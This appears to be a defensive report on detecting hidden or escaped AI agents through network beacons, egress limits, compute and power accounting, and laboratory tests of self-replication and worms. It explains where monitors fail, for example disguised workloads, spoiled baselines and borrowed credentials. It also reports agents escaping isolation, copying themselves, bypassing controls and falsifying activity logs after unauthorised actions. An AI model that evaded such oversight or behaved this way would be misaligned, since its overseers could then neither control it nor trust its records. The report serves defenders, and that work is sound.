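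A list of allowed destinations is harder to maintain where work changes often, because each new tool may need another destination. When the list blocks legitimate work, administrators come under pressure to add exceptions. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had a "deny-by-default" policy for connections to external networks. Even so, OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 through an internal server that supplied software packages.

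### Finding regular contact

Malware often contacts its controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions, and defenders call these contacts beacons. A detector can look for them without reading any messages:

1. It groups connections that have the same source and destination.
2. It calculates the gaps between the start times of successive connections.
3. It measures how much the gaps vary, and flags pairs whose gaps are nearly equal.

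*Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses the average and standard deviation of the gaps between contacts. A low standard deviation suggests a beacon, but a single missed contact can raise it sharply. If a program makes contact after gaps of 60, 61, 59, 60, 62, 60 and 58 seconds, the standard deviation is about 1 second. If the last gap is 120 seconds because one contact failed, the standard deviation rises to more than 20 seconds.

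RITA, a free program for finding beacons, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the gaps from their own median. In this example it is 1 second both before and after the failure. RITA also checks whether the gaps are lopsided, using the quartiles Q1, Q2 and Q3, which divide the sorted gaps into four equal groups:

skewness = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

The result is zero if the middle half of the gaps is evenly spread around the median. RITA combines such measures into a score from 0 to 1, and Sohail reports that defenders consider scores of 0.8 or more worth acting on.

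A detector can find a beacon sooner if the program makes contact more often. Contact every five seconds produces 17,280 requests a day, while hourly contact produces 24. A detector that needs 12 connections to judge a source-destination pair would have them in about a minute at the faster rate and about half a day at the slower one. The hourly beacon is also harder to distinguish from legitimate programs that check for updates or report their status every hour.

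*Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) reduces false positives by considering only destinations that few machines on the network contact. If 1,000 pairs of machines and destinations show regular contact, but 980 involve popular update services, an analyst has only 20 to examine. This works well for a controller with an obscure domain name, but it would miss an agent that calls a popular AI provider.

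The 2014 paper acknowledges that its detector misses contacts with highly variable timing, and adds that attackers didn't commonly use such timing. That assumption may be weaker for agents, whose timing can vary even when they aren't trying to hide. An agent contacts its model after each step, and one step may take two seconds while the next takes ten minutes because the agent is waiting for a program to finish.

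### Tests of beacon detectors

*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector on traffic from Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for authorised security tests that intruders also use. Cobalt Strike can make its traffic resemble visits to well-known websites. The detector uses only metadata, such as the size, direction and timing of messages. It checks which site the traffic appears to go to, then applies a statistical model trained on genuine and imitation traffic for that site. If it can't identify the site, it tries several models.

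The average F1 scores ranged from 0.78 to 1 across the test conditions. A detector that finds 78% of the malicious traffic and is right in 78% of its alerts has an F1 score of 0.78. These are good results, but the main tests covered only four disguises. Malicious traffic is also rarer on an ordinary network than it was in the tests, so a smaller share of the alerts would probably be real. Parssegny and colleagues criticise an earlier study for reporting only accuracy on data that was mostly harmless. If 99% of connections are harmless, a detector that never raises an alert is 99% accurate.

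Sohail's test was less encouraging, though it is hard to interpret. It ran RITA on eleven kinds of simulated traffic, including human browsing, agents and malware, in 60-second runs. Every kind scored 0.0, even the malware that made contact at almost perfectly regular intervals. In the malware runs, the network log contained fewer than 12 connections, too few for RITA to calculate a score, so it reported zero. One malware profile sent about ten requests a second, so many requests probably shared a connection. A detector that counts connections can therefore have very little data about a busy program.

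Sohail attributes the agents' zero scores to their irregular timing and considers this a real gap in detection. The short runs could also explain the scores. According to the published settings, one simulated agent paused for a median of about 4.5 seconds between calls, so it would have made only about a dozen calls in a minute. Another contacted its tools at regular intervals, so irregular timing can't explain its score. The experiment would need to run for hours or days to show whether RITA can detect agents.

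### How long it takes to move a model

Volume is a more useful signal when someone tries to copy a model's weights. The minimum time for the transfer, in seconds, is

t = 8 × P × b / r

where *P* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model), *b* is the number of bytes used to store each one, and *r* is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit per second, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

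| Data to send | 1 gigabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters (30 gigabytes) | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, compressed to a tenth (100 gigabytes) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters (1 terabyte) | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |

The second row is only an illustration, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that compression makes theft considerably faster. It recommends limiting upload speed to what legitimate users need and limiting transfers between machines inside the datacentre.

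A slow connection helps only if someone discovers the transfer before it finishes. At 10 megabits per second, copying the full terabyte takes less than 14 days, Mandiant's median dwell time. The limit would have to be below about 0.24 megabits per second for the copying to take longer than the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, which lasted 393 days. A continuous transfer may attract attention much sooner than a quiet intruder would, but only if it stands out from other traffic. A transfer at 10 megabits per second equals only 0.01% of the traffic on a connection that normally carries 100 gigabits per second.

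A cap on the total amount of data sent out limits theft even if nobody notices the transfer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. The cap still has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. A group of servers that sends out 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs a limit of about 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, copying one terabyte would take about 290 days, even if the theft used all the allowed traffic. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so the paper suggests compressing the answers and lowering the limit. If the answers shrink to a tenth of their size, the same theft would take almost eight years.

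*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining such limits with a rule that every message leaving a model server must match an incoming request. This prevents an unauthorised process on the server from starting a transfer by itself. Somebody outside could still send requests and receive weights disguised as answers, so the paper combines the rule with identity checks on users and checks on the model's outputs.

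### Limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its model weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy outbound traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. It didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

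The announcement described an early version of the system. In the accompanying report, Anthropic said it still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls, and might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The security standard Anthropic was meeting did not cover attackers at the level of an advanced persistent threat. An immediate benefit of setting limits was that the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

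In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training and testing the company's most advanced models offline, using a stored copy of the web. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that complete isolation isn't yet feasible because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

Cutting a model off from the internet makes detection easier because any connection it makes is unexpected. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's system automatically calls security staff and stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At 1 gigabit per second, about 4.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, which is less than 0.5% of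 a one-terabyte model.

But the 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a faulty DNS configuration. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown had failed. Name lookups are short messages, so this route was probably far too slow for sending out model weights, but an attacker with a 1-gigabit connection could send more than a terabyte in that time.

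### An agent that sends only text

Limits designed to protect weights have almost no effect on a remote-model agent, because its weights are already at the provider. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent uses 5 million tokens a day. That is about 20 megabytes of text, which takes 16 seconds to send even at 10 megabits per second. The agent may resend earlier parts of its work with each request, but even if this increased the total a hundredfold, sending a day's traffic would take less than half an hour.

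The amount of traffic might stand out on a server that normally sends very little. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of ways to detect intruders' control channels, recommends separate baselines for each device, service and time of day. But for an agent that uses a remote model, the destination is usually more informative than the volume. Sending twenty megabytes a day to an AI provider is suspicious on a payroll server that uses no AI, but normal on a machine used for programming.

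A self-hosted agent is most likely to appear in network records when its weights are copied to the server, but even a 30-gigabyte download could look like an ordinary backup or software installation. After that, defenders have to rely more on other evidence, such as accelerator use.

### Hunting for programs that call models

A program that calls a commercial model normally needs a key that identifies an account with the provider. It also needs prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model. Encryption hides both on the network, but an analyst with a copy of the program may be able to find them in the file.

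SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, searched for keys to OpenAI and Anthropic models in a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Delamotte's *LLM Malware In the Wild* describes the search rule, which relied on recognisable patterns in the keys, such as a fixed piece of text in OpenAI's. According to SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay*, the search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. The researchers also searched for text that looked like prompts and used a language model to judge whether the instructions were malicious.

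Most of the 7,000 files were harmless cases of leaked keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. A key in a file is therefore weak evidence of malware, but still a reason to check who owns the account.

One of the malicious files was MalTerminal, which prompted GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code giving an intruder remote control of a machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack, so it may have been a demonstration or a testing tool.

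Intruders have used a program known as LAMEHUG or PROMPTSTEAL. Splunk's *From Prompt to Payload* says it arrived as an email attachment disguised as an image generator and contacted an AI model through Hugging Face. PolySwarm, summarising research by Google, reports that the Russian group APT28 used it against Ukrainian targets, and that a model wrote the commands it ran to collect documents and system details. PolySwarm also describes PROMPTFLUX, which contained keys for Google's Gemini models and asked them to help disguise its code.

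These programs call a model for particular tasks, and most are much simpler than an agent that plans its own work. Like such an agent, they lose access to the model if the provider cancels the key. The provider can also examine the account's other requests, which may reveal more infected machines.

Key searches miss programs that don't contain a key. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists free services that require no key among the sources criminals use. A VirusTotal search covers only uploaded files, and a script that an agent wrote for one server may never be uploaded. Defenders can search their own machines for keys they didn't issue. If they already use a decrypting proxy, they can also set it to reject requests to AI providers that carry an unknown key. That would catch an agent using an outsider's account, but not one that had taken the organisation's own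 key.

### Trusted services and indirect ways out

Malware can send its traffic to a destination that the organisation has approved. Akamai describes malware whose messages blend in with ordinary requests to AI models, and mentions SesameOp, a program that used OpenAI's API as its control channel. An organisation that uses OpenAI's models would already allow connections to that address, and it couldn't tell from a connection record whether an employee's assistant or an intruder's program had made the connection. The defender would have to link the connection to a particular process on the server, or ask the provider which account was involved.

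Traffic can also leave through another machine. If server A has no direct internet access but can send requests through server B, a firewall at the edge of the network records only B's connection. Package servers, name-lookup services and proxies routinely make outside connections for other machines. An approved list for these services needs to cover both the outside sites they may contact and the requests each internal machine may send them.

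*Effective Pivot Attack Detection via System and Network Information* (2026) presents Stitch, a detector for traffic that an intruder relays through internal machines. Stitch uses records from inside a server to check whether incoming data led to an outgoing connection. A simpler detector that relied on timing might link unrelated connections, because many occur at about the same time on a busy server.

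In tests on an experimental network, Stitch reduced the average false alarm rate from 42.38% to 0.18% and raised the detection rate by 31% on average. At that false alarm rate, a million harmless events would produce 1,800 false alarms, so a large network would still need to group or filter the alerts. Stitch depends on records from the relaying machine, which the intruder may control.

After the July incident, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new network controls meant to keep the compromise of one job or supporting service alone from opening a route to the internet. OpenAI then had its strongest models try to get past its defences, using hundreds of billions of tokens. Kitson reports that some escaped their isolated environments and others found ways to communicate between machines meant to be separate. OpenAI said its monitoring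 was catching every attempt to get around its security, but acknowledged that more capable models might find weaknesses it didn't know about.

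## Tests of finding unaccounted computation

A self-hosted agent can reason without producing outbound traffic, but it still has to run its model on somebody's accelerators. Compute accounting can reveal that use even if the defender doesn't know what the agent is doing.

### Drawing up the accounts

Compute accounting has four steps:

1. List the authorised jobs. For each one, the scheduler should record the owner, the accelerators assigned to it, and the start and end times.
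2. Measure how busy each accelerator was, how much of its memory was full and how much power it drew. Collect the electricity readings and cloud bills for the same period.
3. Subtract the use that the jobs explain from the measured use.
4. Investigate the remainder, beginning with accelerators that were busy when no job was assigned to them.

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 20,000 hours of authorised work in a day, but the counters show 20,300 busy hours. The extra 300 hours could come from a hidden model running on about 12 accelerators, from maintenance tests, or from crashed jobs that left processes running. If the daily gap normally varies between 200 and 400 hours, a hidden model on six accelerators adds 144 hours and may go unnoticed. It is much easier to find if the defender checks each accelerator separately, because the same six are in use all day with no authorised job.

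Memory use can be a better sign of a hidden agent than processor use. An agent often waits for a command to finish, and its accelerators do little in the meantime. But its model's weights will usually stay in memory, because reloading a large model for every step would be slow.

Electricity meters provide a check that doesn't depend on the cluster's software. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes an energy balance, in which an upstream meter's reading should equal the sum of the downstream readings plus losses. Anything left over is an unmetered load. The electricity company BC Hydro used this method with about 9,000 devices to locate cannabis growers who were stealing power in British Columbia, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100 accelerators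 with their cooling.

### How much hardware a hidden model needs

The number of accelerators needed to hold a model's weights is

n = P × b / m, rounded up

where *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bytes per parameter and *m* is the memory of one accelerator. One terabyte of weights divided by 192 gigabytes is 5.2, so the weights alone fill at least six accelerators of that size. Six have 152 gigabytes left for working memory, which grows with the length of the text the model is processing and the number of tasks it handles at once.

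| Parameters, at one byte each | Weights | Accelerators of 192 gigabytes | Power when busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 gigabytes | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 21 billion | 21 gigabytes | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 671 billion | 671 gigabytes | 4 | 5.7 kilowatts |
| 1 trillion | 1 terabyte | 6 | 8.6 kilowatts |

The power figures exclude cooling and are based on a server with eight such accelerators, assumed to run at 80% of Parshall's rating. A model that spends much of its time waiting would use less power on average.

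The smaller model sizes in these tests are realistic. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran seventeen open-weight models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each on a single accelerator. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran models of up to 671 billion parameters on servers with at most eight accelerators.

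Even the largest model in the table would be hard to find from the electricity reading of a whole datacentre. Its 8.6 kilowatts would be less than 0.1% of the load in a 10-megawatt datacentre, while a meter with a rated error of 0.5% could be wrong by 50 kilowatts. Meters often measure changes in load more accurately than the total. Parshall compared two such meters on either side of a transformer at Caltech, and they agreed to within about 0.02% of the load. A sudden rise of 8.6 kilowatts might then be visible at night when the load is steady, but not during the day if authorised jobs keep starting and stopping.

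### Recognising the kind of work

Rahman and Tajdari studied whether a developer or cloud customer could disguise AI training as other work, which matters to governments that may want to limit large training runs. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of Nvidia accelerator, from a laptop chip to current datacentre hardware. Of these, 867 were training runs, nearly half of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, which means running a trained model, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

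Once a second, the researchers read nine standard counters, including processor use, memory, power and temperature. These readings don't reveal the model's weights or the data it is processing. A program then classified each 30 seconds of readings by combining the votes of 400 decision trees.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Training correctly identified, all runs | 98.9% |
| Other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
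| New types of disguise detected, on average | 92.2% |
| Hardest new disguise detected | 42.6% |
| New disguises spread over several accelerators | At least 99.6% |

The overall accuracy was 98.2%. A classifier trained on eight kinds of accelerator was also almost always right about the ninth.

Rahman and Tajdari developed the disguises over five rounds, alternately inventing ways to fool the classifier and retraining it. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a version of the classifier trained on the other 19. The hardest to detect mixed small updates to a model into ordinary inference. Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a disguise, it detected it every time, but a defender wouldn't have examples of a new method.

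A false alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds, so 1,000 accelerators doing harmless work would produce about 88,000 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a defender could group many of them by job, but the test doesn't show how many jobs would be flagged.

The classifier is poorly suited to finding a hidden agent because it looks for training, and an agent normally runs a model that has already been trained. It would correctly classify the agent's work as not training and raise no alarm. Rahman and Tajdari also built a version that first checks whether the work is AI at all. That version would be more useful on a cluster meant for rendering or physics, but it wouldn't distinguish a hidden model from the authorised models at an AI company. The detection rates above are for training, so they don't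 show how often either version would find an unauthorised agent.

The counter readings also have to be genuine, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls the machine can forge them or replay old ones from permitted work. Instead, they clamped a probe around an accelerator's power cables to record the current. From five seconds of data, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. This is closer to what a defender would need to find a language model on a machine assigned to other work, although all the recordings came from one accelerator.

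Some methods depend even more on the features of training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for power use that rises and falls about once a second as many accelerators calculate and then exchange results. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false alarm rate. Inference doesn't have this steady rhythm, so the method would miss an agent that runs a model without training one.

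### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to compute accounting. The detector learns what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of prohibited work. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current on one accelerator. The declared work consisted of a small language model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and idle time. Kimpson trained the detector on recordings of this work and used separate recordings to set its alarm threshold.

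On the test day, the accelerator switched to hidden training 192 times during declared inference. Kimpson left out four episodes that the recording cut short. The detector found all of the other 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 1,000 accelerators would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. The estimate is very uncertain because the accelerator was idle for all but about half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in that half-hour, but this doesn't rule out a rate of six an hour when the model is running.

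The method depends on recordings that cover all of the declared work and contain no hidden work. When Kimpson left the idle periods out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day, which would make the mistake obvious. Including hidden work in the recordings that set the threshold was much more dangerous, because no alarms revealed the problem. Adding 18 periods of training to 340 legitimate ones reduced detection of the best-hidden training to zero. An agent already running when the defender makes the recordings could spoil them in a similar way. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor with known hidden work that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

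The detector would probably flag an agent's model on an accelerator declared idle, since it flagged all other undeclared work almost continuously. When its recordings contained only text generation, it also flagged prompt reading by the same model. But all the hidden AI work in the test was training. Kimpson didn't test whether the detector could detect one language model running beside another, which is what an agent on an AI company's servers would look like.

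### What a power reading leaves unexplained

The same amount of energy can pay for very different amounts of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, divide the energy used into three parts:

E = (r₁ × C₁) + (r₂ × C₂) + E₀

*C₁* and *C₂* are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r₁* and *r₂* are the average energy each kind of operation uses, and *E₀* is overhead such as idle power. A meter measures only the total energy, *E*.

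On Nvidia's A100 accelerator, an operation in a common number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. For 100 declared operations, an inspector would therefore have to accept anything up to 219 picojoules, even if the work had used only 110. The remaining 109 picojoules could power at most about 43 operations from a real language model, which used at least 2.53 picojoules each. The same energy could power about 214 of the lowest-energy operations measured, but those multiplied zeros and did nothing useful.

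The hidden work also needs time on the machine. With this included, the researchers calculated that a power reading could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of an accelerator's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some number formats run faster than the declared one. In experiments, they hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising energy use above what honest work could have used. The upper limit fell to 5.9% when they assumed that the inspector could re-run the declared work, knew the chip's operating conditions, and had to consider only realistic hidden work.

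An accelerator with no declared work is easier to check, because only the overhead is uncertain. On the A100, that uncertainty was about 41 watts, enough to run language-model operations equal to about 5% of its capacity. These figures apply to an operator with full control of the accelerator. An agent with ordinary permissions would probably be less able to disguise its power use, but the experiments didn't test such an agent.

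### Illicit cryptocurrency mining

Criminals have been running unauthorised computation, such as cryptocurrency mining, on other people's servers for years. A miner performs calculations in return for digital money, so its owner wants as much computing power as possible for as long as possible. This makes mining the nearest observed parallel to a self-hosted agent.

A cloud company can discover mining by comparing activity across its customers' accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on 2 November 2025. Engineers noticed similar techniques in several customers' accounts, where intruders were using stolen credentials. The intruders had miners running within ten minutes of gaining access and set up groups that could each grow to 999 machines. AWS's alerts covered credentials used from unusual places,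 connections to known mining sites and mining programs starting up. None of these alerts relied on a customer noticing a larger bill. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that the harm is already under way by the time a cost alert appears.

A victim on its own may take much longer to notice unaccounted computation. Blackpanda's *Attackers Quietly Mined Crypto for Two Months* (2026) describes an intrusion at a Hong Kong technology company that lasted from December 2025 to early February 2026. The firewall blocked a connection to a malicious site on the first day, but nobody acted on its alerts. The company investigated only after its servers slowed down. It had set no alert for unusual processor load, and the intruder had deleted many of the logs.

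Intruders have also mined cryptocurrency on AI infrastructure. *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* (Arribas Lopez, 2026) describes a case involving an AI gateway, a server that passes requests from an organisation's programs to its AI models. On 12 June 2026 the security company Darktrace saw this server download a file from an address associated with mining software and, a few minutes later, repeatedly contact a mining service. The destination, the number of connections and the lack of similar earlier activity triggered an alert. Darktrace's staff reviewed it and warned the customer, and the server was later shut down. The staff had no logs from the server itself, so they couldn't establish how the mining program had started.

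The next day, someone used another account's long-term key in the same cloud environment to try to list and call AI models. The attempts failed, and Arribas Lopez found too little evidence to link them to the mining. A stolen gateway can give an intruder access to outside models as well as processor time, and an agent that relies on a remote model would value the model access more than the processor time.

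Evidence on how victims usually discover cryptocurrency mining is old. In a 2018 survey of British organisations with at least 250 employees, network monitoring revealed 38% of cases and slower devices revealed about one in six, according to WeLiveSecurity (2018). Staff reported the mining at one in three organisations, according to CoinGeek, which attributes the survey to the software company Citrix. Some of those reports may have been about slow devices, so the shares shouldn't be added together. No reliable published figure seems to exist for the share of cases discovered through bills, or for how long mining typically lasts.

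Cryptocurrency mining can be obvious from the bill for a single machine. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* tested a miner that raised processor use from 13% to 100% and the estimated monthly cost from $20 to $130. But if an organisation has 1,000 such machines, one miner would raise its total monthly bill by only 0.55%, from $20,000 to $20,110.

The published cases probably overstate how easy it would be to find an agent. According to ITPro's *Hacked Google Cloud Platform instances are riddled with cryptominers*, Google reported miners on 86% of hacked machines in its cloud in 2021. That figure covers only known intrusions, and miners make an intrusion easier to discover. An agent doesn't need to use more processors than its task requires or keep contacting a mining service.

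### When the accounts still balance

A small model running on one accelerator uses a tiny part of a large cluster's total computation. A defender can still detect it by comparing each accelerator's activity with its assigned job. This is difficult if researchers can log in and run experiments without using the scheduler, because the company then has no complete list of jobs to compare with. It would have to ask the researchers what they are running, or require them to register the work first.

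An agent that uses a remote model adds almost nothing to the server's load, so the defender has to compare the requests and charges at the model provider with authorised use. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent costs $75 a day, far less than METR's unnoticed loss, which averaged nearly $29,000 a day. Giving each program its own key makes a small charge easier to see. An extra $75 would be hard to notice in a shared bill of $10,000 a day, but it would stand out on the key of a program that normally costs $20 a day.

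The accounts can balance if the agent works inside an authorised job. Suppose a weekly job normally takes between 450 and 550 accelerator-hours. An agent that uses one of the job's accelerators for a day adds 24 accelerator-hours, which is less than the normal variation between weeks. Re-running the job could reveal the difference if the job does the same work every time, but a team of coding agents rarely does. An approved job may also reserve more accelerators than it needs, and the agent could use the spare ones without changing the reservation.

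At an AI company, a hidden agent might instead send its requests to the company's own model service. The accelerators behind that service are supposed to be busy, so the company would have to account for requests rather than accelerator use. If the service answered 1,002,000 requests in a day and the company could match only 1,000,000 to its records of customers and staff, it should investigate the other 2,000. If the agent used a staff member's credential, however, the company's records would attribute the requests to that person, and the totals would match. The company would then have to ask the staff member whether they made the requests.

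## Laboratory studies of agents that persist and conceal

The detection methods described so far all assume that an agent has reached a server and is staying there. Experiments have tested whether agents can do this and, separately, whether they do it or hide it without being told to. Most tests of ability had no defenders, so they show how far an agent can get on an unguarded network but very little about how soon anyone would notice it.

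### Copying a model onto another server

Early tests made self-replication easier for agents. In a 2025 study cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to the target machine, and it copied itself there in 70% of attempts. RepliBench, a set of tests from the same year, scored the necessary skills separately, including copying out model weights and persisting on new hardware. Given ten tries at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% in 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

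In May 2026 Palisade Research, which published the self-replication paper, tested the steps together. A prompt named a second server as the target and told the agents to break into it, find a login credential, copy over a model's weights and the surrounding software, and start the model there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
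|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break into a vulnerable server and set up a model, not how well it could escape from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of its runs.

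In the 47 runs that Qwen3.5-122B did not refuse, it gained full control of the target 30 times but produced only nine working copies of the model. A defender who looked only for an unauthorised model running on the server would have missed the other 21 intrusions.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first. It copied itself to the other three, one after another, within 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. In the repeated tests with Qwen3.5-122B, success fell from 19% at the first step to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. At those rates, one attempt at each step would produce a chain of three about once in 900 tries, though an agent can keep trying if nobody stops it.

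Palisade recorded the runs, but no one acted as a defender. The targets had no intrusion detection, no security software and no limit on repeated requests. Each had one simple weakness and stored login credentials where a real web application rarely would. The paper lists traces a defender could look for, including large file transfers, unusual accelerator use and new processes serving a model. Palisade did not test whether any detector would have raised an alert.

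Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and the weights of Qwen3.5-122B fill about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data within an hour takes an average of about 260 megabits per second, which gives some idea of what a detector would have to notice. An upload limit could slow the copying, but it wouldn't help if the agent downloaded the same weights from a public site, as some agents did without the researchers suggesting it.

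The researchers compare the 30 to 60 minutes with a median detection time of 10 days in Mandiant's cases. The comparison is a little unfair to defenders, because most of the human intruders in those cases were not installing language models. The researchers think an agent's main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have suitable accelerators, can be reached, and are weak enough to enter. They gave their agents the target's name, so the agents did not have to search for one.

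### A worm on a network of 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) covers part of that gap, because its worm had to find its own targets. The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, into a simulated company network of 33 machines. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single accelerator. On average, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper reports 73.8% instead of 70%, which matches dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified rather than by the 33 machines.

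The worm's designers gave it ready-made tools for packaging and launching copies of itself, and with these it succeeded on 88% of the machines it controlled. In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of accelerators, so those runs did not test whether the worm could set up its own model on a captured machine. In a separate test of that ability, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

Every machine on the network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran antivirus software, endpoint detection (security software that monitors the machine it runs on) or an active firewall. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to find or remove. The results therefore don't show how long the worm would last against a security team. It might have been quite easy to detect on a monitored network, since only 44% of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded,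 and each failure would have given defenders another chance to notice it.

Copies on machines without accelerators sent their inference requests to infected machines that had them. On a real network, internal traffic records could also reveal these requests, even if the agent sent nothing outside. For example, it would be unusual for a camera or printer to repeatedly contact a graphics server. Surviving copies could reinfect a machine that had just been cleaned, so a defender who finds one copy should look for the others before removing it.

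The worm altered its own code several times after failed attempts, although nobody had told it to, and sometimes got past local security controls this way. Although the researchers had built the worm themselves, they therefore did not rely on its logs alone to establish where it had spread. They also probed each machine independently for running agent processes and administrator access, and reported only what both the logs and the probes showed. They enforced containment from the hypervisor, beneath the machines the worm could reach. Both measures put the theoretical argument about compromised machines into practice.

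### Unrequested actions in the UK institute's tests

When an agent spreads because it was told to, that doesn't show what it would do without the instruction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy. But none of the models it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

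AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

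| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The other five models showed no such behaviour in 44 runs, but that is too few to rule out a low rate. If each run had a 6.6% chance of such behaviour, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. The runs were also not fully independent, which weakens the evidence further. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left behind.

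In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When challenged, the agent altered the record of its earlier activity to make that activity look harmless.

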